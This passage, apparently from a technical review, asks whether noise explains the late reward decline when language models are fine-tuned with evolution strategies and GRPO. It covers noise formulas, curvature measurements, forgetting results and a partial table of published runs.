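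The argument that hopping lowers reward also has a gap. The two basins in the simulation are equally deep, so a model that moves from one to the other ends up no worse. Reward would decline only if the noise tended to move the model into a worse basin.

Constant noise could make reward rise and then fall if the worse basin is wider. In the long run, the time spent in each basin is proportional to exp(−L/ε) divided by the square root of the product of the basin's curvatures, where L is the loss at its bottom. If ε is again 0.001 and the worse basin's bottom has a loss 0.01 higher, depth alone would give that basin about 1/22,000 as much time as the better one. But if its curvature were 18% lower in each of 100 directions, the extra width would make up the whole difference. With many directions, small differences in width can outweigh a difference in reward, although a training run may be far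 too short to reach this long-run balance.

Flat directions can also slow escape. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) extends the law to basins whose lowest points form a connected set instead of a single point. In the simplest case, each perfectly flat direction multiplies the waiting time by about 1/√ε, apart from constants, as the noise becomes small. With ε = 0.001, that is a factor of about 32. The wait is longer because the weights can move around a large area but can leave only through a narrow pass. This correction assumes that the pass is curved in every direction, and it may not apply if the flat directions stay flat there too.

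All these escape times assume constant, normally distributed noise. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) studied SGD with a squared-error loss, where the noise gets stronger as the loss rises. The escape rate then depends on the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the bottom, rather than the difference between them. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) adds that noise with occasional very large jumps can lead to quite different escape behaviour.

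The little direct evidence available suggests that fine-tuned models may have few barriers to cross. Hoy and colleagues tested mixtures of the weights of a model trained with ES and one trained with GRPO, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way between them. Accuracy changed smoothly, and the mixtures often matched or beat the two trained models. However, testing only three intermediate points could miss a narrow barrier, and reward decay was not a criterion for choosing these runs.

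A more direct test would mix the weights from the peak of a decaying run with the weights from its end, in varying proportions, and measure the reward of each mixture. If reward fell steadily from the peak to the end, there would be no barrier on the straight line between them and no sign of a hop. A dip in the middle would be consistent with a hop but wouldn't prove one, because a curved path might avoid the dip.

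Researchers could also continue a decayed run with less noise. If noise within one basin caused the decline, the reward should recover. In the worked example, quadrupling N after reward has settled at 0.949 would recover half of the possible gain in about 350 steps. A model trapped in a worse basin would mostly stay there, because less noise makes it harder to leave.

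## Do evolution strategies and GRPO produce the noise the explanation assumes?

ES with z-scored rewards produces nearly the noise that the explanation assumes, but GRPO probably doesn't. The quadratic model adds random steps that are equally strong in every direction and throughout training. The noise in z-scored ES is almost exactly like this, although it doesn't depend on σ in the way the quadratic model assumes. GRPO's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it may fade as the model being trained gets more answers right.

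### Population size and σ

In the quadratic model, the noise in the estimated slope has variance σ²/N in every direction. But Liang and colleagues also give a formula for the noise in the ES estimator, in which the variance is proportional to 1/(Nσ²). Doubling σ therefore quadruples the variance in the quadratic model but, other things equal, cuts it to a quarter in the estimator formula.

The factor 1/σ² comes from the update rule, which divides the weighted sum of perturbations by σ. A smaller σ therefore magnifies the randomness in that sum. Liang and colleagues note that the spread of rewards can depend on σ, and use σ²/N only as a local approximation.

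A formula from Dailey and colleagues shows when each version applies. Let s be the standard deviation of the perturbed models' rewards. Then

s² = σ²|g|² + ½σ⁴ tr(Q²) + τ²

where |g| is the steepness of the slope, Q is the curvature matrix (C in the quadratic model), tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures, and τ measures fine-scale roughness. Even with greedy decoding, the reward jumps up and down over distances much shorter than a typical perturbation, and these jumps act like random errors in scoring.

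If the program subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by s, the noise in the slope estimate has variance s²/(Nσ²) in most directions, which is

(1/N) · ( |g|² + ½σ² tr(Q²) + τ²/σ² )

When σ is small, roughness dominates and the noise grows as σ shrinks. When σ is large, curvature dominates and the noise variance is proportional to σ²/N, as in the quadratic model. So the model's assumption could hold for large perturbations but can't hold for all of them.

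Z-scoring changes this again, because it divides the rewards by s. The squares of the z-scores always add up to N, so the length of the update is about α√(d/N) on any landscape. The length doesn't depend on σ or the rewards, which affect only the direction of the step. For a model with 7 billion weights, Dailey and colleagues' formula implies that the squared length varies by only about 0.002% from one update to the next. The exception is when all the perturbed models get exactly the same reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that ES then has no signal.

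The noise is also nearly equal in every direction. Z-scored ES adds some extra noise along the slope and in stiff directions, but the formulas imply that the variance in any one direction is at most about five times the usual level, and it gets that high only if one direction has almost all the curvature. The extra noise is negligible in flat directions, which matter most for the late decay.

The table compares the typical random change to a single weight in one update.

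| Version | Random change per weight | If N is four times larger | If σ doubles and α stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic model | ασ/√N | Halves | Doubles |
| ES with raw rewards | About αr/(σ√N), where r is the typical reward | Halves | Roughly halves |
| ES with z-scored rewards | α/√N | Halves | Stays the same |

All three versions predict the same effect of changing the population size N, so Liang and colleagues' finding that reward decays later and less with larger populations is evidence for noise in general, but it can't show which version is right. Varying σ can distinguish between them.

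The step size α has to stay fixed in such a test. Qiu and colleagues' usual recipe, which Hoy and colleagues followed, sets α to half of σ. Under that rule, the random change in z-scored ES is σ/(2√N), so its variance is proportional to σ²/N after all. Someone who doubled σ and α together would see more noise and might take it as support for the quadratic model, even though the larger step size caused it.

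Dailey and colleagues varied σ with everything else fixed, on small Sudoku puzzles. After 300 updates, very small and very large values both gave worse results than values in between. In the quadratic model, a smaller σ cannot lower the expected reward at any point in training, so the result at small σ counts against the model's noise formula, at least for z-scored ES. The experiment doesn't show how σ affects a late decline, because it compares the runs at only one point in training.

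In z-scored ES, σ affects how strongly the update pulls the weights back towards the optimum. The average update is ασ/s times the slope, so the pull is weak when s is large compared with σ. Hoy and colleagues worked out how far the weights spread if s stays constant. From their result, each curved direction eventually reduces the reward by about

αs / (4Nσ)

where the quadratic model has ασ²/(4N). The ratio s/σ is lowest at an intermediate σ. If accumulated noise causes the decay in z-scored ES, then at fixed α the reward should settle highest at an intermediate σ, and lower on either side. The quadratic model predicts that it settles higher the smaller σ is. Nobody seems to have run ES long enough at several values of σ to find out.

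### When noise costs more than an update gains

Dailey and colleagues also worked out how much reward a single z-scored update gains on average. If the weights move by Δ, the reward changes by about g·Δ − ½ΔᵀQΔ. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. On average, the update moves a distance fα uphill, where f = σ|g|/s. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the perturbed models' rewards track the slope. The uphill movement raises the reward by αf|g|.
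2. The update also moves the weights at random, with variance α²/N in each direction. In a direction with curvature λ, this costs ½λα²/N on average.
3. Adding up this cost over all directions replaces λ with tr(Q), the sum of all the curvatures.

The expected gain is therefore about

αf|g| − α² tr(Q)/(2N)

This leaves out two smaller losses, one from overshooting along the slope and one from the extra noise in stiff directions.

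The gain reaches zero when f|g| = α tr(Q)/(2N). As the model approaches the top, the slope gets gentler and the useful part of the update adds less reward. The noise penalty doesn't shrink with the slope, so progress stops before the model reaches the top. A larger population lowers the penalty and lets the model get closer.

At this point the reward has stalled, but it need not fall. If every direction has the same curvature, the slope gets steeper as noise pushes the weights further from the optimum. The steeper slope pulls them back more strongly, so the reward hovers around the same level. For a sustained decline, the expected gain has to stay negative for many updates.

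The earlier worked example, with one stiff direction and 100 flat ones, shows how this can happen. Noise lowers the reward by 0.0002 per update, half of that in the stiff direction and half in the flat ones. The reward peaks near step 33, when the pull raises it by as much as the noise lowers it. The stiff direction then settles, and its pull offsets only the 0.0001 lost to noise in that direction. In the flat directions, the weights have barely moved from their optimum, so there is almost no pull to offset the loss there. The reward falls by about 0.0001 per update at first, and levels off only once the weights have drifted far enough in the flat directions for the pull to offset the noise.

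A growing noise penalty could also turn a stall into a decline. Dailey and colleagues show that the perturbed models score below the current model by an average gap of ½σ² tr(Q). The penalty per update is therefore this gap multiplied by (α/σ)²/N. If α is half of σ and the population is 30, the penalty is the gap divided by 120. With a gap of 0.12, noise lowers reward by about 0.001 per update, or 0.1 over 100 updates if nothing offsets it.

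This gap grew in their runs. On Sudoku and Countdown, perturbing the original model hardly changed the average reward. By update 100 the same perturbations clearly lowered it, and by update 500 they lowered it more. The quadratic model can't reproduce this growth because its curvature is constant. If the penalty grows while the slope gets gentler, the reward can fall even without a large group of slow, flat directions.

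In the Sudoku run, however, the penalty was probably still small. Dailey and colleagues took the model at every hundredth update, drew 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes, and measured the change in reward. The average gain rose with population size and levelled off at a population of around 30. If noise had been reducing the gain much at that size, larger populations would have kept helping. A small penalty fits the rise in reward through nearly all of the run, but it makes the decline that Liang and colleagues saw at the same population size harder to explain. Their much longer Countdown run may have reached a point where the slope was gentler or the penalty higher.

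The penalty can be small even though most of the movement is random. For their 7-billion-parameter model and a population of 30, Dailey and colleagues estimate about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every useful one. This is a best case because it assumes f = 1; at f = 0.1, the ratio would be 150,000. If the irrelevant directions had no effect at all on reward, moving along them couldn't cause a decline, so the explanation holds only if many of them have a slight effect.

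### How far random steps carry the weights

If nothing pulled the weights back, the squared distance from the original weights after T updates would be about α²Td/N. Hoy and colleagues tested this formula on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. They used α = 0.00075 and a population of 30. After 100 updates, the formula gives

√(0.00075² × 100 × 4.02 billion / 30) ≈ 87

The measured distance was 87.28. The same model was then trained on three more tasks for 100 updates each. The formula gives a total distance of about 174, and the measured total was 173.00.

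GRPO moved the weights a distance of only 1.00 on the first task and 1.84 over all four, so ES moved them about 90 times as far for similar accuracy. The two methods also moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 to 0.0003 between their total changes.

Hoy and colleagues also ran ES for 500 updates on a single task with the Qwen model and a Llama model with about 3 billion weights. The squared distance grew steadily, 3.6% more slowly than predicted in Qwen and 2.4% faster in Llama. The prediction used no parameters fitted to the data.

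Z-scoring guaranteed part of this agreement by fixing the length of each update in advance. The more informative result is that successive updates barely cancelled out or reinforced each other, so in most directions the pull towards an optimum was too weak to matter within 500 updates.

This still leaves room for curvature in many directions. 3.6% of 4 billion directions is about 145 million, and the total distance would hardly change if the pull had stopped the weights from drifting in that many. We also can't tell from the distance whether a direction is perfectly flat or would take thousands of updates to respond. Hoy and colleagues' result is good evidence that z-scored ES produces the assumed noise, but it doesn't show how much the noise lowers reward.

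In the Llama model, the weights in most normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, did stop drifting. Their squared distance reached 90% of its final value by about update 130, whereas a steady random walk would take until update 450. Hoy and colleagues interpret this as a pull balancing the noise, which is what the quadratic model predicts for curved directions.

Rounding could also explain it. One such list in the Qwen model never changed, and random noise alone wouldn't leave thousands of numbers unchanged. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. The random change per weight in these runs was about 0.00014, so if the program stored the weights in this format, most changes to weights near 1 would be lost to rounding. Repeating the run in a more precise format would show whether the pull is real.

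### GRPO's noise depends on direction

GRPO's noise comes from the choice of prompts and from the answers the model happens to sample. A different batch would raise or lower the probabilities of different answers, and so move the weights somewhat differently.

If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the probability of any sampled answer, GRPO's gradient has no component in that direction, and so no noise there. ES randomly perturbs the weights in all directions, including ones that don't affect the model's answers.

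Under GRPO, the weights can still drift in directions that change an answer's wording but not its correctness. The reward is nearly flat along these directions, but updates from the sampled answers still move the weights. If noise causes the decay under GRPO, it may well act along directions like these.

Liang and colleagues extend their analysis to uneven noise in an appendix. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how strong it is in each direction and how directions vary together. Let V describe the spread of the weights around the optimum in the same way, and let H be the curvature matrix of the loss. After one update, the spread becomes

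V′ = (I − αH) V (I − αH) + α²Σ

where I is the identity matrix. The pull towards the optimum shrinks the existing spread, and the noise adds new spread. Eventually the two balance, and for small steps this gives the Lyapunov equation:

HV + VH ≈ αΣ

The weights spread out until the pull removes spread as fast as the noise adds it. The eventual loss of reward is still α/4 times the noise variance summed over the curved directions, so a direction with no noise adds nothing to this loss, however flat it is.

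For GRPO, H is the curvature of the surrogate loss, and the weights settle around the best point for that loss, which may not be best for the task reward. The equation also assumes that Σ stays constant. Liang and colleagues suggest estimating Σ from the differences between gradients on small batches but don't report any estimates. Without them, there is little reason to think that GRPO's noise lies in the directions needed to produce a decay.

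The distance GRPO travels doesn't establish whether it produces the assumed noise. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, the distance levelled off within about 50 of the 79 updates, but their listed settings lower the learning rate linearly during training. If the rate fell to zero by the last update, even a pure random walk would have reached about 95% of its final squared distance by update 50. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence that GRPO would have little noise at a constant learning rate.

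Hoy and colleagues model GRPO as gradient ascent without noise. This idealization helps explain why GRPO moves the weights so much less than ES. But if it were exactly right, Liang and colleagues' explanation couldn't apply to GRPO.

### GRPO's noise may fade near success

GRPO's noise also changes during training, because a group of answers with identical rewards contributes neither signal nor noise from the reward. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that such a group's advantages are exactly zero, even with the small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the group.

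If each of a group's G answers to a prompt has probability p of being right, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also derives the average squared advantage when the program subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. This average is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, a rough measure of how strong the noise is. With division, every group with both right and wrong answers has an average squared advantage of 1, so the overall average is the share of such groups.

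For groups of eight answers, the formulas give:

| Chance that an answer is right | Groups with identical rewards | Average squared advantage, with division | Average squared advantage, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO keeps the noise strong for longer, much as z-scoring does in ES. But GRPO compares answers to one prompt at a time, and their right-or-wrong rewards often tie, while the average rewards over many prompts that ES compares rarely all tie. So as a model approaches a perfect score, GRPO's noise can almost disappear, but the noise in z-scored ES stays at full strength.

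In practice, the noise may stay fairly close to constant. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers per group. The share of groups with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The share of mixed groups therefore fell from about 46% to 38%, which would reduce the noise variance by less than a fifth if nothing else changed.

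The effect could be much larger on a small training set. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports no learning in a GRPO run with only 30 prompts. Each prompt would have come up about 80 times in 300 updates, and the paper suggests that most groups soon stopped contributing. This is plausible, but nobody measured the share of groups with identical rewards. Liang and colleagues trained on 100 GSM8K problems with a model that could already solve about 80% of similar problems, so many of their groups may have had identical rewards from the start.

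The noise also fades after a collapse. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, 85% of groups provided no gradient at the worst point of training. A model that gets almost everything wrong may keep doing so, because it has neither a signal to help it recover nor much noise to move it elsewhere.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the slope and curvature of a prompt's expected reward are at most proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate, so both also weaken near success. The proof assumes a simplified model with exactly one correct answer per question. The paper also checks the link between curvature and reward variance in real training on GSM8K and MATH.

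If this holds more generally, the reward for a well-learned prompt looks more like a plateau than the rounded peak in the quadratic model. Noise and curvature both shrink as the model approaches the plateau. Much as in the earlier example with noise proportional to curvature, the model should then settle close to the top instead of reaching it and drifting away.

Prompts that the model hasn't learned could sustain the noise. If the model still gets some problems right half the time, those problems dominate the updates, and the noise they add may change weights that other problems depend on. A problem with a 99% success rate produces a correction in only about 8% of its groups, so damage could build up before training repairs it. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular early in training but became more coupled later, when this kind of interference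 would be more likely. Still, as performance on the learned problems dropped, more of their groups would contain both right and wrong answers, and the returning corrections would tend to limit the decline.

### Whether one explanation can cover both methods

For z-scored ES, the noise is about as constant and even as the explanation requires. This leaves open whether enough directions have the right curvature for the noise to lower the reward.

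Noise could still cause a decline under GRPO, but probably not in the same way. After the first task in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the squared distance from the original weights was about 7,600 under ES and 1 under GRPO. If random movement reduced reward by the same amount per unit of squared distance under both methods, the loss from all of GRPO's movement would be thousands of times smaller than the loss from ES's. To lose a similar amount, GRPO would have to move the weights in directions that affect reward much more strongly.

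GRPO seems to move the weights in sensitive directions. Hoy and colleagues started from the original model and moved its weights in a straight line along the total change each method had made. Along the GRPO line, accuracy rose within a very short distance, then fell quickly once the weights had passed the trained model. Along the ES line, accuracy improved much more gradually. A decline under GRPO could therefore come from small errors in sensitive directions, whereas Liang and colleagues' explanation relies on long drifts in nearly flat ones.

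This weakens the argument that similar curves under two such different methods must have the same cause. Both declines could involve noise and still need separate explanations. For GRPO, a simple first check would be to record the share of mixed groups and the variation between batch gradients before and after the peak. If both measures dropped sharply before the reward began to fall, constant noise would be an unlikely cause.

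## Does the fine-tuning landscape have the curvature the explanation needs?

Fine-tuning landscapes probably have the few sharply curved directions that the explanation needs, but nobody has shown that they have enough slightly curved ones. Researchers have mostly measured how a model responds to one random change in its weights. This gives a rough estimate of the total curvature but doesn't show how many directions share it, and the depth of the late decline depends on that number.

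The idea of a few stiff directions comes from older work on neural networks. Liang and colleagues cite Sagun and colleagues (2017) and Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), who found that most curvatures in the Hessians of trained networks were near zero and a few were far larger. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning can succeed even if the weights move only within a small random subspace, and that larger models need a smaller one. These findings make a few stiff directions plausible, but they don't settle whether the other directions are perfectly flat or slightly curved, since both look like zero next to the largest curvatures.

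### How many curved directions would be enough

Under z-scored ES, each curved direction eventually lowers reward by about αs/(4Nσ), where s is the standard deviation of the perturbed models' rewards. With the usual settings of Qiu and colleagues (α = 0.0005, σ = 0.001, N = 30) and an assumed s of 0.02, each direction lowers reward by about 0.00008, so a fall of 0.05 needs about 600 curved directions out of billions.

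Those directions also need the right curvature. With the same settings, noise along a direction of curvature 100 does most of its damage in about 200 updates, compared with about 2,000 for a curvature of 10. These curvatures are much larger than those in the earlier example because one ES update changes each weight by only about 0.0001.

If 600 directions have curvatures between 10 and 100, their total curvature is between 6,000 and 60,000. On average, a random perturbation lowers the reward by ½σ² times this total, or between 0.003 and 0.03. So a landscape could produce a visible decay even if a typical perturbation lowers accuracy by only a point or so.

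### Random changes to the original models

Liang and colleagues estimated the gain to expect from the best of N random perturbations, rather than trying to measure the full range of curvatures. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on the tasks GSM8K, ARC-C and WinoGrande. For each combination of model, task and σ, they drew 240 random perturbations and scored every perturbed model on the same 320 training prompts. They then repeatedly picked N of the 240 at random and averaged the highest gain from each pick.

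The best-of-N gain rose quickly, then levelled off at an N of about 30 to 40. Larger models didn't need a larger N. Liang and colleagues take this as support for their view that only a small set of directions has much curvature, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to the model.

They report most gains and losses as a share of the headroom, the gap between the original model's accuracy and a perfect score. This greatly affects comparisons between models, so the table converts their GSM8K averages back into percentage points.

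| Model size | Original accuracy | Perturbed models that improved, σ = 0.001 | Average change, σ = 0.001 | Average change, σ = 0.003 | The same change as a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61% | 0% | −9 points | −58 points | −1.49 |
| 1.5B | 80% | 44% | About 0 | −13 points | −0.66 |
| 3B | 90% | 29% | −1 point | −18 points | −1.77 |
| 7B | 94% | 11% | −1 point | −6 points | −1.05 |

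The 3-billion-parameter model loses the most from the larger perturbation as a share of headroom, but the smallest model loses more than three times as much in percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model's headroom is about 19 of the 320 questions, so each question makes up 5% of it.

For the two largest models, an average loss of about one point at σ = 0.001 implies a total curvature of about 20,000. That is within the range that could produce a visible decay, but the curvature could come from hundreds of slightly curved directions or from a single, very sharply curved one.

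The quadratic approximation is also rough at these distances. Under it, tripling σ should multiply the average loss by nine, but the loss grew by a factor of about six in the largest model and nineteen in the 3-billion-parameter one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from almost no change to a loss of 13 points.

### Why best-of-N gains level off

Best-of-N gains level off for many distributions because better results get rarer. Suppose the perturbed models' rewards follow a bell curve centred on the original model's reward, with standard deviation s. The best of 10 will be about 1.54s above the centre, the best of 30 about 2.04s, the best of 50 about 2.25s and the best of 100 about 2.51s. The gain has no upper limit, but each increase takes many more draws. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this flattening is generic and would appear even with an unlimited supply of perturbations.

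One of their summary measures, N₉₀, is especially likely to be similar across models. It is the smallest population that achieves 90% of the gain at 50, the largest population they evaluated. For a bell curve centred on no change, N₉₀ is 29 however many weights the model has. Their plots for real models show values of roughly 20 to 40. Dividing by headroom doesn't change N₉₀, because it rescales the whole curve without changing where it flattens.

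A simple example shows why the number of weights matters so little. On a slope with no curvature and only one uphill direction, a random perturbation changes the reward by σ|g| times a standard normal number, where |g| is the steepness. This holds for any number of weights, so the best-of-N curve has the same shape with ten weights as with ten billion.

Searching at random in so many dimensions limits the size of the gain instead. With 7 billion weights, the best of 30 random perturbations raises the reward by about 2σ|g|, whereas a move of the same length straight uphill would raise it by about 84,000σ|g|. A landscape with no curvature would also produce the levelling off near 30, so the levelling off is not evidence of low-dimensional curvature. The tests do show that helpful perturbations stay common enough in larger models for 30 draws to find some, provided σ is small.

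Some of the measured gain may also be luck. If a perturbation flips 16 borderline answers at random, the score typically moves up or down by about four questions. The best of 30 such perturbations would gain about eight questions, even if the model got no better at maths. Scoring the best perturbations on new prompts would show whether their gains were luck, but Liang and colleagues report no such scores.

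ES doesn't learn by picking the best perturbation, either. In a 500-update run, Dailey and colleagues chose the best of 30 perturbations each time and shrank it to the length of a normal ES update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the usual weighted average. On a plain slope, this method would move the weights only about 37% as far uphill per update as the weighted average.

The main limitation in applying these results to the decay is that Liang and colleagues perturbed only the original models, before any training had raised the reward. They also focused on the best-performing perturbations, while the decay depends on the average harm from many random steps. And they applied each perturbation in a single jump, so their results don't show how much of the damage training would correct along the way.

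Under Qiu and colleagues' settings, random steps alone would move each weight by about 0.004 over 2,000 updates, slightly further than the jump of 0.003 that made the 1.5-billion-parameter model lose 13 points. But in a real run, each update also pulls the weights back along the directions that matter most, and we can't tell from the perturbation tests how much of the damage would remain.

### Curvature estimates on GSM8K

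Liang and colleagues also estimated curvature more directly, using 100 GSM8K prompts and five random seeds per model. From the rewards of perturbed models, they estimated the Hessian of the smoothed reward, which is the average reward over random perturbations around the current weights. They then measured how many directions share the curvature, using the effective rank and the participation ratio.

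Dailey and colleagues define the participation ratio as

r = (tr Q)² / tr(Q²)

where tr Q is the sum of the curvatures and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. If ten directions have the same curvature and all others are flat, r is 10.

Both measures fell as the models got larger. Liang and colleagues conclude that scaling mainly adds weakly curved directions, while a small set of directions still has most of the curvature. But neither measure can normally fall below 1, and the plotted values are around 10⁻⁸. Liang and colleagues probably divided by the number of weights, although they don't say so.

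If so, the number of important directions may have grown even though their share of all directions fell. The plotted participation ratio falls by a factor of about three from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of weights rises fourteenfold. A ratio of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the smallest model would mean about 10 important directions, and 6 × 10⁻⁹ in the largest would mean about 40.

A few dozen directions would still fit the idea that few are stiff. But both measures have a more basic weakness as guides to the decay, because large curvatures dominate them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10,000 and a thousand others have a curvature of 10. The participation ratio is only 4, but under the settings above, the thousand slightly curved directions would eventually lower the reward by about 0.08, and the stiff one by less than 0.0001. A low participation ratio can therefore occur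 with a large decay or with none.

### Sensitivity grows during training

Dailey and colleagues' evidence is more relevant because they perturbed models during training as well as before it. Every 100 updates in their Sudoku and Countdown runs, they tried 300 random directions at nine perturbation sizes, from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002, and scored each perturbed model on all 800 training problems.

For the original model, larger perturbations mainly increased the spread of rewards, much as they would on a slope without curvature. By update 100, perturbations also lowered the average reward, and by update 500 they lowered it more. Liang and colleagues' model can't explain this change because its curvature is fixed.

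A bell-shaped hill would match these results more closely. If its height is exp(−x²/2), the hill curves downwards at the top, has no curvature at x = 1 and curves upwards further out. A model that starts on the side of such a hill reaches more downward curvature as it climbs.

The scoring may also provide a simple explanation. When a model gets many problems wrong, a random change could fix some answers as well as break others. Once the model gets nearly everything right, there are few wrong answers left to fix and many correct ones that a random change could break.

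These results also suggest that the curvature involves many directions. A single stiff direction would badly degrade some perturbed models and barely affect others, depending on how far each moved along it. Consistent losses across nearly all the models require many curved directions, whose effects average out.

Dailey and colleagues' formulas turn this into a lower limit on the participation ratio, r. The average loss in reward is √(r/2) times the spread of rewards that curvature alone causes, and other sources can only add to that spread. So if the perturbed models score k standard deviations below the current one on average, r must be at least 2k². A gap of three standard deviations implies a participation ratio of at least 18, and a gap of five implies at least 50.

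The true number could be far higher. Dailey and colleagues note that one could calculate it by also estimating how much of the variation comes from curvature, but they don't publish such an estimate.

Their result makes the formulas for the peak time and the noise floor unreliable as numerical predictions, because those formulas treat curvature as constant. It also makes measurements on an original model a poor guide to what happens hundreds of updates later. The reward rose through nearly all of these runs, so they don't show what the landscape looks like during a decay. Repeating the perturbation tests at and after the peak of a decaying run would provide that evidence.

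### Whether the flat directions are really flat

Long random movements do little harm to performance on the task being trained. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of their final ES and GRPO models, accuracy showed no marked drop on any of the four tasks, even though ES had moved the weights a distance of 173, about 90 times as far as GRPO. The GRPO model is so close to the original model that moving from the ES model to it mostly undoes the ES movement.

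This suggests that most directions are nearly flat, but can't show that they are perfectly flat. Suppose the random movement had lowered the ES model's accuracy by three points. The average curvature per direction would then be about 0.000002. Over 4 billion directions, that adds up to about 8,000, as much as 800 directions with a curvature of 10 would contribute. A three-point drop would also be hard to detect, since the GRPO models' final accuracies varied between seeds with standard deviations of about 1 to 7 points.

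Many of these directions do matter for other abilities. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points as ES training moved through the four tasks, ending at 73.8%. If random movement on a quadratic landscape caused these drops, they should be about equal. They are roughly compatible with that, but four measurements are too few to establish that cause.

Hoy and colleagues also moved the weights in purely random directions and saw general abilities decline in much the same way as along the ES direction. However, instruction-following improved under ES.

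Accuracy on earlier training tasks is more relevant to the decay. Hoy and colleagues trained models on Countdown first, then kept testing them on it while training on the other three tasks. The Llama model's Countdown accuracy fell under ES from 37.4% to 34.9%, then 29.3%, then 20.3%. Under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. The Qwen model's average over three seeds fell from 74.5% to 64.9% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO. The final ES figure varied widely between seeds.

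Once training on Countdown stops, ES keeps adding random steps, but nothing pulls the weights back towards values that suit Countdown. The decline is therefore consistent with Countdown reward curving slightly along many directions. Learning the new tasks may have caused some of the decline, although GRPO learned them without a similar loss.

Performance on earlier tasks fell much more sharply with 300 ES updates per task than with 100. But when Hoy and colleagues trained the Qwen model on a single task, it was more accurate on that task after 300 updates than after 100, and this was true for all four tasks. So for at least 300 updates, learning the current task outweighed any harm from the noise.

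### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues attribute the falling HellaSwag accuracy in their Countdown run to large, widespread weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. The evidence is only an association from one model, one training task and one test of old abilities, as they partly acknowledge.

Ba and colleagues suspect overfitting to the 200 training examples. They ran ES for two passes through the GSM8K training set and tested three models on five other tasks. Average single-answer accuracy changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points, so ES caused little general forgetting.

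Two results count against the overfitting explanation, though. GRPO trained on the same number of Countdown examples without losing accuracy on HellaSwag. Accuracy on validation puzzles also levelled off under ES, with no clear sign of the fall that overfitting would cause. ES might overfit in ways that GRPO doesn't, but neither group tested this by changing only the size of the training set.

Less random movement could also explain why Ba and colleagues saw less forgetting. They used a step size of 0.00025, half of Qiu and colleagues' usual value, and their two passes through GSM8K took only about 230 updates. If Abdi and colleagues used the usual step size, their weights would have randomly moved about nine times the squared distance by update 500. Training on 200 examples with a much larger population would help distinguish between the explanations, because it would reduce the random movement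 without adding data.

Ba and colleagues also argue that the useful weight changes are concentrated in a small subset of the weights. In the trained models, they reset every weight that had changed by no more than 0.001 to its original value. This removed about 78% of the changes in the Llama model and 79% in the smaller Qwen model, but lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.4 points.

However, the sizes of the changes look much like the result of random movement. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008, 47% would be smaller than 0.0005, 79% smaller than 0.001 and 94% smaller than 0.0015. The measured shares for the Llama model were 48%, 78% and 93%. The larger changes may just be the tails of this bell curve.

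The many small changes also contribute little to the total movement. Resetting 78% of them in the Llama model removed about 31% of the squared distance from the original weights. Even if the useful part of the training were spread thinly over all the weights, about two-thirds of it would survive the reset. The experiment therefore leaves most of the random movement in place, so it can't show that this movement is harmless. When Ba and colleagues raised the limit to 0.0015, the Llama model lost 3.3 of the 4.0 points it had gained from training.

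In the largest Qwen model, the small changes may have done some harm. ES training lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 91.8% to 91.0%, and resetting 98% of the changes brought it back to 91.8%. Small losses spread over many slightly curved directions would produce this result. But resetting so many changes also brings the model close to its original state, so accuracy would recover in the same way if a few harmful directions had caused the loss.

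## Does the decay appear on every task and dataset?

Researchers have shown the decay on only some tasks, but they haven't ruled it out on any. The published declines under ES come from GSM8K, Countdown and TREC (sorting questions by type). On other tasks, models finished far better than they started, but most of these runs were short or had only a few reported scores.

### The published ES runs

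In the table, B stands for a billion weights and a dash marks a missing value.

| Task | Source | Model | Training examples | N | σ | α | Updates | Reward or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 10, 20, 30 | – | – | 500 | Rose, then fell |
| Countdown | Liang and colleagues | – | – | 10, 20, 30 | – | – | 2,000 | Rose, then fell |
| GSM8K | Ba and colleagues | 0.5B | – | 8 | – | – | 300 | Fell after update 100 |
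| GSM8K, TREC | Cho and Han | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 16 per update | 2 pairs | 0.001 | 0.001 | 200 | Collapsed with z-scored rewards |
| Countdown | Abdi and colleagues | 1.5B | 200 | – | – | – | 500 | Levelled off |
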